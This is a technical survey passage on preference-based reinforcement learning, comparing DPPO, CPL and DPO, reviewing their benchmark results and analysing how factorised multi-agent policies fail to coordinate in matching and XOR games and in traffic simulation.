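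The loss puts negative distances into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of scores:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPPO}} = -\log \frac{e^{-d(\pi,\sigma^+)}}{e^{-d(\pi,\sigma^+)} + e^{-\lambda d(\pi,\sigma^-)}} = \log\left(1 + e^{\,d(\pi,\sigma^+) - \lambda d(\pi,\sigma^-)}\right).$$

CPL borrowed its conservativeness parameter $\lambda$ from DPPO. In both methods, values below 1 keep the policy near the recorded actions. At $\lambda = 0$, the rejected segment would drop out of the loss, and the policy would only learn to imitate preferred segments.

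Suppose a robot's action is its speed in metres per second. In the preferred two-step segment, it drives at 0.8 and then 0.6, and in the rejected segment, it drives at −0.4 and then 0.2. The table compares an untrained policy with two possible results of training.

| Policy | Speeds in the preferred states | Speeds in the rejected states | $d(\pi,\sigma^+)$ | $d(\pi,\sigma^-)$ | Loss, $\lambda = 1$ | Loss, $\lambda = 0.5$ |
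|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.4, 0.2 | 0.0, 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Close to the data | 0.7, 0.5 | 0.3, 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Far from the data | 1.9, 1.7 | 1.3, 1.9 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 0.44 | 0.83 |

The last policy drives much faster than the robot did in either recording, yet with $\lambda = 1$ it has the same loss as the policy close to the data. With $\lambda = 0.5$, its loss is hardly better than with no training.

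DPPO and CPL have similar losses despite their different origins. If a CPL policy is a normal distribution of fixed width around a central action, the log-probability of a recorded action is a constant minus a multiple of its squared distance from the centre. CPL then compares distances, as DPPO does, but squares them and adds them up with a discount.

### What "without reward modeling" means

The title of An and colleagues' paper says that DPPO works "without reward modeling". This is true if "reward model" means a function that assigns a number to each state-action pair. DPPO instead uses a preference model, which only predicts which of two segments the judge would choose. You can predict preferences by adding up a reward model's rewards over each segment, but a preference model does not show how much each step contributed.

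A preference model can therefore represent judges whose choices don't come from adding up rewards, such as a judge who looks mainly at how a recording ends. DPPO also needs no value functions or reinforcement learning in the second stage, but it still trains a model of the judge, and the policy inherits that model's mistakes. The network pools each segment into a preference score, which makes it much like a reward model for whole segments. In the language-model experiment, the predictor was a reward model, because An and colleagues used its output as the reward for a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

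CPL trains only the policy, so it has no preference predictor that could make errors. But it can learn only from pairs that somebody has labelled, unless it uses a separate predictor, as in Hejna and colleagues' test on human preferences. With 100 human comparisons, CPL has 100 pairs to train on, while DPPO can use its predictor to label any two stored segments.

### Robot control with human preferences

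An and colleagues tested DPPO in 2023 on ten data sets from D4RL, a standard benchmark for learning from fixed recordings. Six came from simulated robots that run, hop or walk (the Gym tasks), two from a robot hand with 24 joints that manipulates a pen (Adroit), and two from a robot arm that does kitchen jobs in a set order. The preferences came from people. Some were already public, and the researchers collected the rest using written guidelines, judging the running robot themselves.

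The main baseline was Preference Transformer (PT), which fits a transformer as a reward model and then uses either IQL or CQL to learn a policy from fixed data. For reference, An and colleagues also ran IQL and CQL with the true rewards. The average scores below are scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and an expert policy scores 100.

| Tasks | DPPO | PT with IQL | PT with CQL | IQL, true rewards | CQL, true rewards |
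|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gym | 78.8 | 67.8 | 62.2 | 82.7 | 85.1 |
| Adroit pen | 75.7 | 48.0 | 25.0 | 52.6 | 43.3 |
| Kitchen | 51.0 | 44.1 | 13.2 | 54.7 | 11.8 |

On three of the six Gym data sets, one of the PT baselines scored higher than DPPO, but by less than two points. DPPO's scores varied much less between training runs. On the two hopping data sets, its standard deviation was about 5 points, compared with 26 and 32 for PT with IQL.

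DPPO's most striking result is on the pen tasks, where it beat even the algorithms that had the true rewards. An and colleagues suspect that value functions are hard to learn when an action has 24 dimensions. A baseline that imitated the 10 per cent of recordings with the highest rewards under PT averaged only 28.4 on the pen tasks, even though the pen data include human demonstrations, which might favour any method that imitates. The same baseline averaged 47.2 on the kitchen tasks, close to DPPO, and beat DPPO on one of the two kitchen data sets (53.4 against 49.4), although An and colleagues write that DPPO won on every task.

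The researchers also removed each regulariser in turn on one of the hopping data sets and found that DPPO needed both to perform well, though their exact strengths mattered less. They then added the smoothness regulariser to PT with IQL. Its average rose from 48.0 to 51.8 on the pen tasks, still far behind DPPO, but from 44.1 to 49.4 on the kitchen tasks. This suggests that most of DPPO's lead in the kitchen came from a smoother model of the judge, and that only its lead on the pen tasks came from training the policy directly. The kitchen evidence is weak, though, because the paper reports identical figures for both kitchen data sets, possibly by mistake.

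DPPO kept its lead on the hopping tasks when the researchers varied the number of comparisons. With 200 comparisons on one data set, PT with IQL produced a robot that stood still. DPPO also had the best average when a program judged the comparisons by choosing the segment with the higher total reward.

The baselines may have been weaker than they needed to be. *Inverse Preference Learning* (2023) reports that a new implementation of a plain reward model, which scores each step separately, did far better than the one in the PT paper. The comparison used human preferences from the same collection that An and colleagues used for the hopping robot. An and colleagues did not test DPPO against a plain reward model.

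### The language-model experiment

An and colleagues also ran a preliminary test on the language model OPT-1.3b. They trained a smaller model on 161,000 human comparisons of answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and used it as the predictor for DPPO and as the reward model for PPO. In this version of DPPO, the language model generates pairs of answers during training, which DPO does not require, and the predictor labels them. A penalty for departing from the original model replaces $\lambda$.

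For each of 300 prompts, three people compared an answer from a trained model with one from the original model, and the majority vote decided which was better. The DPPO model won 69.7 per cent of its comparisons and the PPO model 66.7 per cent. The difference is nine prompts, which could easily be due to chance. DPPO also reached a slightly higher average reward (4.52 against 4.34) while staying slightly closer to the original model. The experiment shows that DPPO can train a language model about as well as PPO in this setting, but it did not include DPO.

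### Later tests

Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) later showed in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* that standard algorithms can learn good policies from the D4RL benchmark even when the rewards are random or negative. These algorithms avoid actions that are missing from the data, which can be enough to do well on D4RL. A good score there is therefore weak evidence that a method has learned what the judge wants. Choi and colleagues built new data sets, partly from the MetaWorld robot-arm tasks, on which algorithms do not learn good policies from wrong rewards.

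DPPO did badly on these tasks. Kang and Oh (2025) compare five methods on eight of them in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, taking DPPO's figures from Choi and colleagues. With 500 preference comparisons, DPPO succeeded in 15 per cent of attempts on average, against 49 per cent for a plain reward model with IQL and 41 per cent for PT. IQL with the true rewards reached 86 per cent. Doubling the number of preference comparisons raised DPPO's average only to 16 per cent, so a shortage of them was probably not its main problem.

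A program made these labels by adding up true rewards, which suits a reward model. But DPPO had worked with such labels on D4RL, so the labels are unlikely to explain the whole gap. A more likely cause is that the recordings came from policies of very uneven quality. When both segments in a pair are poor, DPPO still pulls the policy towards the better one. An algorithm with a value function can do better by combining good steps from different recordings.

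These results matter more for judging DPPO than its 2023 scores, because the newer data sets were designed to test whether a method learns from the preferences. They may also help explain why no later method seems to extend DPPO. Kang and Oh use it only as a baseline for their own method, which goes back to using a reward model.

### DPPO for joint actions

No one seems to have published a version of DPPO for several agents either. Bui and colleagues come closest with O-MAPL, but that method learns a value function for the team and uses no distances. The following analysis is based on DPPO's formulas, which no experiment has tested on teams.

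The predictor would need little change, since it could take recordings of the whole team as input. It would, however, have to learn from a few hundred comparisons how a judge evaluates many more combinations of actions. The policy loss raises harder questions, starting with how to measure the distance between a team's policy and a joint segment. The simplest choice is to add up the agents' separate distances, $d = \sum_i d_i$. Training then changes agent $i$'s policy in the direction that reduces

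$$w \left( d_i(\pi_i, \sigma^+) - \lambda\, d_i(\pi_i, \sigma^-) \right),$$

where the weight $w$ depends on how badly the team as a whole fits the comparison and is the same for every agent. Suppose two robots carry a table to the far wall, but one of them jerks sideways on the way. If the judge prefers this recording to one in which the table falls, training pulls the clumsy robot towards its jerk as firmly as it pulls the other towards its smooth walk.

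As with CPL, more comparisons help if the jerk doesn't affect which recordings win, because the pull and the push then roughly cancel when $\lambda = 1$. A lower $\lambda$ makes the pull stronger than the push, which keeps the policy near the data but also preserves each robot's bad habits. CPL has the same difficulty with credit assignment, because the log-probability of a factorised policy is also a sum over agents.

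A second problem arises when there are two good ways to act. Suppose the robots meet an obstacle and must both go left (−1) or both go right (+1). In half of the preferred recordings they go left and in half they go right, while in the rejected ones they drive straight on (0). The robots cannot tell from their observations which way to go, and each always chooses the same action. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and one-step segments, the average losses are:

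| Team's action | Loss with separate distances added up | Loss with one distance for the joint action |
|---|---|---|
| Both left | 1.68 | 1.32 |
| One left, one right | 1.31 | 1.54 |
| Both straight on | 2.13 | 1.63 |

The rejected recordings stop the robots from averaging left and right and driving into the obstacle. But if the loss adds up separate distances, it is lowest when the robots pull the table in opposite directions. The loss penalises this less than going left together, because pulling in opposite directions is half right in every preferred recording, while going left together is entirely right in half of them and entirely wrong in the others.

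The other column treats the joint action as one list of numbers and takes a single straight-line distance, as DPPO's original formula would. Going left together now has the lowest loss of the three. This distance requires information about both robots, but only during training, so they could still act separately afterwards. It does not solve the credit problem, since training still moves each robot towards its own recorded action, whether that action was good or bad.

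The result also depends on how evenly the recordings are split. Even with separate distances, going left together beats pulling apart once more than about 63 per cent of the preferred recordings go left.

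## When a joint policy can be split into one policy per agent

DPO and CPL can be applied to a team by treating it as a single agent whose action is the joint action $\mathbf{a}$, and their derivations carry over unchanged. Both methods score behaviour by its log-probability, and a joint action has only one log-probability under a given policy. They therefore avoid the choice DPPO requires of how to measure the distance between a team's policy and a recording.

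Assume for now that every agent sees the whole state. If the policy is factorised, the logarithm in the CPL score turns the product over agents into a sum:

$$S(\sigma) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_t \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi_i(a_{i,t} \mid s_t).$$

The CPL loss compares two such scores as before. If the reference policy is factorised too, the DPO loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = \log\left(1 + e^{-\beta \sum_i \Delta_i}\right), \qquad \Delta_i = \sum_t \left( \log \frac{\pi_i(a^+_{i,t} \mid s^+_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref},i}(a^+_{i,t} \mid s^+_t)} - \log \frac{\pi_i(a^-_{i,t} \mid s^-_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref},i}(a^-_{i,t} \mid s^-_t)} \right).$$

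Each agent computes its own $\Delta_i$, and the trainer only has to add the $n$ numbers. *Direct Post-Training Preference Alignment for Multi-Agent Motion Generation Models Using Implicit Feedback* (2025) applies a multi-agent extension of CPL to simulated traffic, and Liu and colleagues apply DPO to teams of language models under the name MADPO. The derivation of MADPO assumes that the available policies can produce any probability distribution over the team's full histories, but agents that choose independently cannot produce all of these distributions.

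### The additivity condition

For CPL, the consequence follows in four steps:

1. In the maximum-entropy framework, the optimal joint policy satisfies $A^*(s,\mathbf{a}) = \alpha \log \pi^*(\mathbf{a} \mid s)$.
2. The log-probability of a joint action under a factorised policy is a sum of terms, each of which depends on one agent's action only.
3. Training can recover $\pi^*$ exactly only if some policy of the permitted form equals $\pi^*$. Theorem 1 of Hejna and colleagues takes this for granted when it assumes a sufficiently flexible policy.
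4. A factorised policy can therefore be exact only if $A^*(s,\mathbf{a}) = \sum_i f_i(s, a_i)$ for some functions $f_i$.

Conversely, if the advantage is such a sum, then $\pi^*$ is a product of factors $e^{f_i/\alpha}$, and rescaling each factor to sum to 1 gives one policy per agent. The same condition applies to the KL form of CPL and to one-step DPO if the reference policy is factorised.

The same condition appears in work that learns from rewards. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *FOP*, proved that their factorised policies converge to the global optimum. Wang, Ye and Lu (2022), in *More Centralized Training, Still Decentralized Execution*, point out that this proof assumes an optimal joint policy that factorises. They show that the team's action value must then be a weighted sum of individual values plus a term that depends only on the state. Pang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in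 *Value-Guidance MeanFlow for Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove the converse for policies that stay close to recorded behaviour. If the recorded policy factorises and the team's value is a sum of individual values, the best such policy also factorises.

With two agents and two actions each, additivity means that

$$A^*(1,1) + A^*(2,2) = A^*(1,2) + A^*(2,1).$$

This means an agent's gain from switching actions does not depend on what the other agent does. Like the sums in value decomposition, the condition rules out tasks such as two robots lifting a table together. Additive rewards do not guarantee this independence. If two delivery robots earn separate rewards but share a doorway, their optimal advantages include the future reward lost if they arrive there together, which depends on both robots' actions.

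### The matching game

The simplest test of how much a factorised policy loses when the condition fails is a one-step game. Two robots choose left or right at the same moment and earn a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The calculation below is an original derivation from the two losses, not a published result.

Let $\alpha = 1$. The optimal joint policy gives each joint action a probability proportional to $e^{r}$, which is 2.718 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. The four terms add up to 7.44, so each match has probability 0.366 and each mismatch 0.134, and the robots match 73 per cent of the time. The optimal advantage is −1.01 for a match and −2.01 for a mismatch. The advantages of the two matches add up to −2.01 and those of the two mismatches to −4.01. These sums would be equal if the advantage were additive, so it is not.

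The robots now choose independently, the first going left with probability $p$ and the second with probability $q$. Their log-odds of going left are $u = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$ and $v = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$. For each of the six possible comparisons, the table gives the difference between the CPL scores and the probability that a judge who follows the regret model makes the choice named.

| Choice | Score difference | Judge's probability |
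|---|---|---|
| Both left over both right | $u + v$ | 0.50 |
| Left-right over right-left | $u - v$ | 0.50 |
| Both left over left-right | $v$ | 0.73 |
| Both right over right-left | $-v$ | 0.73 |
| Both left over right-left | $u$ | 0.73 |
| Both right over left-right | $-u$ | 0.73 |

The third row is a reason to raise $v$, and the fourth is an equally strong reason to lower it. If the data contain all six comparisons equally often, the expected penalties for these two rows add up to

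$$\ell(v) = \log\left(1 + e^{-v}\right) + \log\left(1 + e^{v}\right),$$

in which the 0.73 no longer appears, because each term collects a weight of 0.73 from one row and 0.27 from the other. The last two rows give $\ell(u)$ in the same way, and the total is

$$L(u,v) = \ell(u) + \ell(v) + \tfrac{1}{2}\ell(u+v) + \tfrac{1}{2}\ell(u-v).$$

This is an ordinary logistic regression. The function $\ell$ is strictly convex with its minimum at zero, so $L$ has a single minimum at $u = v = 0$. There, each robot chooses between its two actions with equal probability, so they match half the time. The average penalty is 0.69, the same as for guessing, while the best unrestricted joint policy reaches 0.62. The result would be the same if the judge never made a mistake, or if we added any number of comparisons in the same proportions.

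For DPO with a factorised reference, the score differences contain $\beta(u - u_{\text{ref}})$ and $\beta(v - v_{\text{ref}})$ instead of $u$ and $v$. The loss is lowest at $u = u_{\text{ref}}$ and $v = v_{\text{ref}}$, so training ends at the reference policy regardless of how well that policy coordinates.

Independent robots could do better than this by both always going left, which would make them match every time. At $\alpha = 1$ the bonus for randomness is large enough to make coin-tossing the best factorised policy under the maximum-entropy objective, but at low enough temperatures it isn't. *Maximum Entropy Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) shows that when no agent can gain by changing its policy alone, each agent chooses an action with probability proportional to $e^{\bar Q_i/\alpha}$, where $\bar Q_i$ is the action's value averaged over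 what the other agents do. In the matching game with $\alpha = 0.25$, one solution has both robots going left with probability 0.98, and they match 96 per cent of the time. The balanced CPL loss still leads to coin-tossing at this temperature, since $\alpha$ only rescales $u$ and $v$.

This happens because the balanced loss is strictly convex and so has only one minimum. Swapping left and right for both robots leaves the loss unchanged, so that minimum must treat left and right alike. Convexity helps when there is a single agent, but it prevents a team from settling on one of two equally good conventions. The expected reward, $pq + (1-p)(1-q)$, allows either convention because coin-tossing is a saddle point. If both robots slightly favor the same side, each gains by favoring it more.

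### What breaks the tie

Real comparisons are seldom so evenly balanced. Suppose both robots already go left with probability 0.60, and the trainer draws pairs of joint actions from this policy, has the judge compare them, and runs DPO with the same policy as reference and $\beta = 1$. "Both left" now turns up 36 per cent of the time and "both right" only 16 per cent, so comparisons that favour going left are more common. Let $x$ be the amount that training adds to each robot's log-odds, which by symmetry is the same for both. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

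$$0.36\,(g(x) - 0.731) + 0.16\,(g(x) - 0.269) + 0.24\,(g(2x) - 0.5) = 0,$$

where $g$ is the logistic function. The solution is $x = 0.186$, which moves each robot from 0.60 to 0.644 and raises the match rate from 52 to 54 per cent.

The gain is small, but it accumulates if the trainer samples new pairs from the updated policy and makes that policy the new reference. Four more rounds take the robots to 0.70, 0.78, 0.86 and 0.92, at which point they match 86 per cent of the time. Only the first step is possible with a fixed data set, because every round requires new answers from the judge.

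A fixed data set can also break the tie, and make the team better, by leaving out one good joint action. If it has no comparisons involving "both right", a factorised policy can fit all the remaining ones exactly, with $u = v = 1$ under CPL. Each robot then goes left with probability 0.73, and they match 61 per cent of the time, or 96 per cent with $\alpha = 0.25$.

Unlike in the matching game, it often matters which convention the agents settle on. *Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via In-Sample Sequential Policy Optimization* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes a game with three actions in which matching on A, B or C gives a reward of 5, 10 or 20, and any mismatch gives −20. In its data set, each agent chooses A 80 per cent of the time. An agent whose partner behaves as in the data averages 0 from A and −16 from C, so both stay with A, the worst of the three conventions.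 If pairs of joint actions are drawn at random from this data set, only about one pair in 78 compares "both C" with "both A".

Liu, Lin and colleagues reward randomness so that agents keep trying rare actions, and the 2023 paper on maximum entropy does the same in a similar game. This approach relies on learning action values from rewards, so it does not apply directly to a method that learns only from comparisons.

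### The XOR game and recorded data

The best published support comes from the XOR game, which is the matching game with one agent's actions relabelled, so that two agents earn a reward only if they choose different actions. *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) proves that value decomposition cannot represent this game's rewards if each agent must find its part of the best joint action by maximising its own value. But two separate policies trained by policy gradient on the expected reward can learn one of the two optimal solutions, and which one they learn depends on how they are initialised.

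The relabelling matters when all agents share the same network, which developers often choose to save parameters. Sharing is harmless in the matching game, since two identical robots can both go left. In the XOR game, identical agents that choose A with probability $p$ earn $2p(1-p)$ on average, which is at most 0.5. Fu and colleagues found that giving the shared network each agent's number as an extra input was enough to solve this problem. In a game where two agents must cross a narrow bridge in opposite directions, this raised the average reward from −0.64 to −0.48, the best possible. In a StarCraft battle of five units against six, it raised the win rate from 35 to 89 per cent.

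When agents learn from recorded data, they can no longer settle on a convention by reacting to each other. *Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Score Decomposition* (Qiao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes two robots that must choose the same apple out of two. If half the recorded teams went to one apple and half to the other, a robot that imitates only its own recorded actions goes to each apple with probability 0.5. With $n$ agents and two conventions, separate imitation spreads the team evenly over $2^n$ joint actions, of which only two are right, so five agents would coordinate about 6 per cent of the time.

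This matters for DPO because its reference policy is usually trained to imitate data. If a factorised reference is trained on such a mixture, each agent chooses at random, independently of the others, and training on balanced comparisons then does not change the policy. Qiao and colleagues expect mixtures in practice because many tasks have more than one good solution, researchers pool recordings from different teams to save money, and large data sets often do not record which agent was which.

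Experiments show that the problem also occurs outside imitation. In a version of the XOR game tested in *AlberDICE* (2023), two existing methods that optimise over joint actions during training produced agents that each chose their actions with equal probability. The AlberDICE method reached a correct pair of actions on every data set.

Liu, Lin and colleagues describe another way simultaneous updates can fail. Suppose the data make both agents inclined to choose A. Each would get a higher reward from B if its partner stayed with A, so both switch to B and fail to coordinate. If the second agent updates only after the first has switched, its best choice is to stay with A. All of these experiments used rewards. They support the claim that factorised policies have trouble when there are several conventions, but nobody seems to have tested the balanced CPL and DPO losses on such a game.

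### Ways to coordinate

Several methods avoid the problem, and they differ mainly in what the agents need when they act. The match rates below are for the matching game with $\alpha = 1$.

| Remedy | Match rate | What it requires when the agents act |
|---|---|---|
| A central policy | 73% | A controller that has all the observations and sends each agent its action |
| Choosing in sequence | 73% | Each agent sees the current choices of those before it, and waits for them |
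| A shared random signal | 73%, or up to 100% | All agents receive the same random number at the same time |
| One convention | Up to 100% | Nothing beyond each agent's own policy |

The first two rows reach only 73 per cent because they reproduce the optimal policy for that temperature, including its randomness. Lowering $\alpha$ raises this percentage.

A central policy removes the restriction. In one variant of MADPO, a coordinator writes the joint response from the joint history. A central policy is rarely an option for robots with an unreliable radio link or cars from different manufacturers.

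Choosing in sequence keeps one policy per agent but lets each depend on earlier choices:

$$\pi(\mathbf{a} \mid s) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i(a_i \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1}).$$

Any joint policy has this form by the chain rule of probability, so the additivity condition is no longer needed. In the matching game, the first robot tosses a coin and the second copies it with probability 0.73. When they match, their log-probabilities are −0.69 and −0.31, which add up to the joint advantage of −1.01, up to rounding. *Towards Efficient LLM Grounding for Embodied Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024) derives the general result, with a separate normalising term for each agent, and shows that it still holds if the reference policy is factorised. CPL and DPO need little modification because the recordings already contain every agent's actions.

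Fu and colleagues tested sequential choice on a four-agent version of the XOR game, in which all agents must choose different actions. Of the 256 joint actions, 24 are correct. The sequential policy learned to produce all 24, while independent policies always settled on one. But the sequential policy learned more slowly, particularly in games with many agents, and it requires agents to pass on their chosen actions without error. Fu and colleagues recommend it mainly to researchers who want varied behaviour as well as a high reward.

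A shared signal, such as a random number that all the agents see, lets them coordinate while acting at the same moment, without seeing each other's choices. If the robots have agreed in advance that an even number means left and an odd number means right, they always choose the same side and still use both sides equally. They can also use the number to draw a joint action from any distribution, with each robot carrying out its own part. Game theorists call a stable arrangement of this kind a correlated equilibrium, and Fu and colleagues note the connection. The agents must also agree on what situation they are in, or they will interpret the same number differently.

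Most teams need only one convention for coordinating their actions. Wang and colleagues prove that for any joint policy with dependence between agents, some independent policy earns the same expected reward. In their example, two agents choose AA or BB with equal probability, and this policy can be replaced by one that always chooses AA. The theorem does not help an algorithm find the independent policy, so Wang and colleagues train a sequential policy and an independent one side by side. The sequential policy collects the experience, and the agents use the independent one when they have to act alone.

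Qiao and colleagues use the order of the agents only in the constraint that keeps each agent close to the data. This constraint takes the earlier agents' actions into account, so that the agents imitate the same convention. A reference policy that coordinates does not give DPO similar help in the balanced matching game if it treats left and right alike, because the loss is then still symmetric and convex. Either the data or the reference has to favour one convention.

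### When each agent sees only part of the state

So far every agent has seen the whole state. In a Dec-POMDP, each agent sees only its own history, but the optimal advantage $A^*(s,\mathbf{a})$ depends on the full state. If two states look the same to an agent but require different actions, $\alpha \log \pi_i$ cannot equal the advantage in both, so CPL's identity fails even if the advantage is an exact sum over agents.

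A small calculation, again derived from the loss, shows how much this can matter. Two robots sort parcels into a left-hand and a right-hand bin. Each handles its own parcels and their rewards add up, so they have nothing to coordinate. The judge can read the labels, but the second robot cannot. The right-hand bin is correct for 80 per cent of the second robot's parcels, and the correct bin is always worth 5 more than the wrong one. With $\alpha = 1$, the best policy for a robot that cannot read the labels chooses the right-hand bin with probability 0.95, because that bin is worth 3 more on average.

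Suppose the comparisons differ only in this robot's action. The judge prefers right in 99.3 per cent of comparisons when the parcel belongs there and in 0.7 per cent when it doesn't, which comes to 80 per cent overall. CPL fits that overall figure, so the robot chooses right with probability 0.80. That probability reflects how often right is the correct choice, but the robot should have learned which choice is better on average.

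CPL can favour the wrong action when the stakes are unequal. If the parcels for the left bin contain medicine and misplacing one carries a penalty of 50, right is now worth 6 less than left on average, and the best policy almost never chooses it. But the judge was already nearly certain about these parcels, so the overall preference for right hardly changes, and the CPL policy still chooses right with probability 0.79. A reward model with access to the whole state could in principle represent the higher stakes, although their size would be hard to infer from near-certain answers.

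An agent's history can narrow the gap if it contains clues to the hidden part of the state. Most practical methods rely on this. Wang and colleagues assume in their proofs that every agent sees the full state, but in their experiments they replace the state with each agent's own history. Pang and colleagues state their result in terms of local observations, but assume that each agent's share of the team's value depends only on what that agent observes.

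Histories do not help CPL learn actions whose purpose is to obtain information. If the second robot stops to scan a label, a judge who compares it with optimal play under full information counts the stop as lost time, because a robot that already knew the label would not have stopped. The regret model counts such pauses against a segment, so CPL learns to avoid them. It also learns to avoid pauses in which one robot signals to another what it has seen.

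## Multi-agent CPL and DPO in practice: traffic simulation and teams of language models

Two groups have used these losses to train several agents at once. In *Direct Post-Training Preference Alignment for Multi-Agent Motion Generation Models Using Implicit Feedback*, Tian and Goel (2025) train the road users in a traffic simulator. In their work on MADPO, Liu and colleagues train small teams of language models that share a task. In both cases a program produced the training preferences, so the results show how well the losses can train a team, but not how well they would work with human judges.

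### Preferences without annotators

Companies that build self-driving cars test them in simulated traffic, which is only useful if the simulated road users act like real ones. Tian and Goel first train a model with one million parameters to imitate traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. The model receives a map and one second of recorded traffic, and generates the next eight seconds for up to 128 cars, cyclists and pedestrians. Preferences are meant to correct the mistakes that remain after imitation, such as a pedestrian who walks into an oncoming car.

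Asking people for these preferences would take too long. Five participants ranked 500 pairs of simulated scenes, taking 0.7 seconds per pair with one road user, 9.8 seconds with 20 and 42.1 seconds with 80. Tian and Goel estimate that one person would need 633 days to label the comparisons they used.

Instead, a program ranks simulated scenes by how closely they resemble what really happened:

1. From the start of each recorded scene, the model generates 64 different continuations, called rollouts.
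2. For every road user at every moment, the program notes five features: whether it has collided, its distance from the edge of the road, its clearance from others, its control effort and its speed. Their weights are 10, 5, 2, 1 and 1.
3. The program measures how far each road user's features are from those in the recording, and adds up these distances over all road users.
4. It marks the 16 nearest rollouts as preferred and the 16 farthest as rejected, which gives 16 comparisons per scene. It discards the 32 in the middle.

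The distance in the third step comes from optimal transport, a method for finding the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another:

$$d(\xi, \xi_e) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{\mu^i} \sum_{t,\,t'} \mu^i_{t,t'} \left\| \phi^i_t - \phi^{i,e}_{t'} \right\|.$$

Here $\phi^i_t$ is the weighted list of features for road user $i$ at moment $t$ of the rollout, and $\phi^{i,e}_{t'}$ is the same list at moment $t'$ of the recording. The number $\mu^i_{t,t'}$ is the share of moment $t$ that the program matches with moment $t'$, and the program must match every moment in full.

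Suppose a recorded car drives at 10, 10, 0 and 10 metres per second over four seconds, because it stops for a pedestrian. A simulated car that stops one second earlier has speeds of 10, 0, 10 and 10. Comparing the speeds second by second gives an average difference of 5, but the transport distance is 0, because the program can match the two stops. The other features limit this tolerance for differences in timing. If the simulated car drives at full speed while the pedestrian is right in front of it, the transport distance is large, because the recording contains no moment with both high speed and low clearance.

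Tian and Goel checked the distance by using it to rank 128 rollouts, then scoring groups of 32 for realism. Groups closer to the recording scored higher. The usual measure, the average displacement between simulated and recorded positions, stopped being informative once the rollouts were reasonably realistic.

### One loss for all road users

Tian and Goel use the KL form of CPL, with the joint action of all road users in place of a single agent's action. For a preferred rollout $\xi^+$ and a rejected rollout $\xi^-$ in scene $c$, training minimises

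$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{S(\xi^+)}}{e^{S(\xi^+)} + e^{S(\xi^-)}}, \qquad S(\xi) = \sum_t \gamma^t \alpha \log \frac{\pi_\theta(\mathbf{a}_t \mid \mathbf{a}_{<t}, c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\mathbf{a}_t \mid \mathbf{a}_{<t}, c)}.$$

The "max" in front of this expression in the paper must be a misprint, because maximising it would train the model to favour the worse rollouts, and the paper's curves show the opposite.

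Both rollouts start in the same scene and run for the full eight seconds, so with $\gamma = 1$ this is the DPO loss.

Whether the score splits into one term per road user depends on the underlying model, MotionLM. Seff, Cera and colleagues (2023), in *MotionLM*, define it by

$$\pi(\mathbf{a}_t \mid \mathbf{a}_{<t}, c) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} \pi(a_{i,t} \mid \mathbf{a}_{<t}, c).$$

Road users choose independently within a time step, but each choice depends on what everyone did in earlier steps. The policy is therefore factorised in the sense of the additivity condition, but only within each step. Seff and colleagues justify this by human reaction times. Drivers generally need at least half a second to lift their foot off the accelerator when the car ahead brakes, and MotionLM's road users react to each other every half second.

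Independent choices do much less harm when steps are short. Suppose two cars meet at a narrow gap where one must go and the other must wait. If each picks at random, they choose badly half the time. If they can try again every half second and keep to an arrangement once they find one, they will find it within four attempts with probability 0.94, provided that their early mistakes do no damage. In scenes with two interacting road users, Seff and colleagues found that the predicted paths overlapped at a rate of 0.029 when the road users reacted to each other twice a second and 0.040 when they never did.

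The simulator also avoids the problem of partial observation because one network controls all the road users and has access to everyone's past actions, which separate robots would not have. But a single comparison still has to train many choices. At MotionLM's two actions per second, a scene with 128 road users puts 2,048 log-ratios into each score.

### What the comparisons improved

Tian and Goel measured realism with the score from Waymo's simulation challenge, which compares 32 rollouts with the recorded scene. Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues (2026), in *RLFTSim*, give its formula:

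$$\text{realism} = \sum_{d} w_d \left[ \prod_{(i,t)} \hat P_{d,i}\!\left(k^*_{d,i,t}\right) \right]^{1/|V|}.$$

For each feature $d$ and road user $i$, the simulated values from the rollouts form a histogram with 20 bins. At each moment, the recorded value falls in some bin $k^*$, and the score uses the share of simulated values in that bin. The feature contributes its weight $w_d$ times the geometric mean of these shares over all $|V|$ combinations of road user and moment. For example, if the share is 0.5 for half of the combinations and 0.125 for the rest, the feature contributes $0.25\,w_d$.

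| Training after imitation | Motion | Interaction | Map compliance | Composite realism | Displacement error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.417 | 0.778 | 0.815 | 0.721 | 1.398 |
| Imitating the best rollouts | 0.410 | 0.781 | 0.826 | 0.723 | 1.428 |
| CPL, pairs ranked by displacement | 0.393 | 0.780 | 0.812 | 0.714 | 1.379 |
| CPL, pairs ranked by transport distance | 0.415 | 0.786 | 0.867 | 0.739 | 1.413 |

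Higher is better in every column except the last. CPL raised the small model's composite realism from 0.721 to 0.739, while displacement error became slightly worse. SMART, a much larger model with 102 million parameters, reached 0.761, so CPL made up nearly half the difference between the two models. The paper doesn't report variation between training runs.

Most of the improvement came from map compliance, which rose by 0.052, while the interaction score rose by only 0.008. Staying on the road is something a car can learn without regard to anyone else. The experiment is therefore good evidence that CPL can train many agents at once, but weaker evidence that it teaches them to coordinate. (The same table gives the rival model Trajeglish identical sub-scores and a composite of only 0.721. That row is probably wrong, because imitating the best rollouts gave lower sub-scores but a higher composite.)

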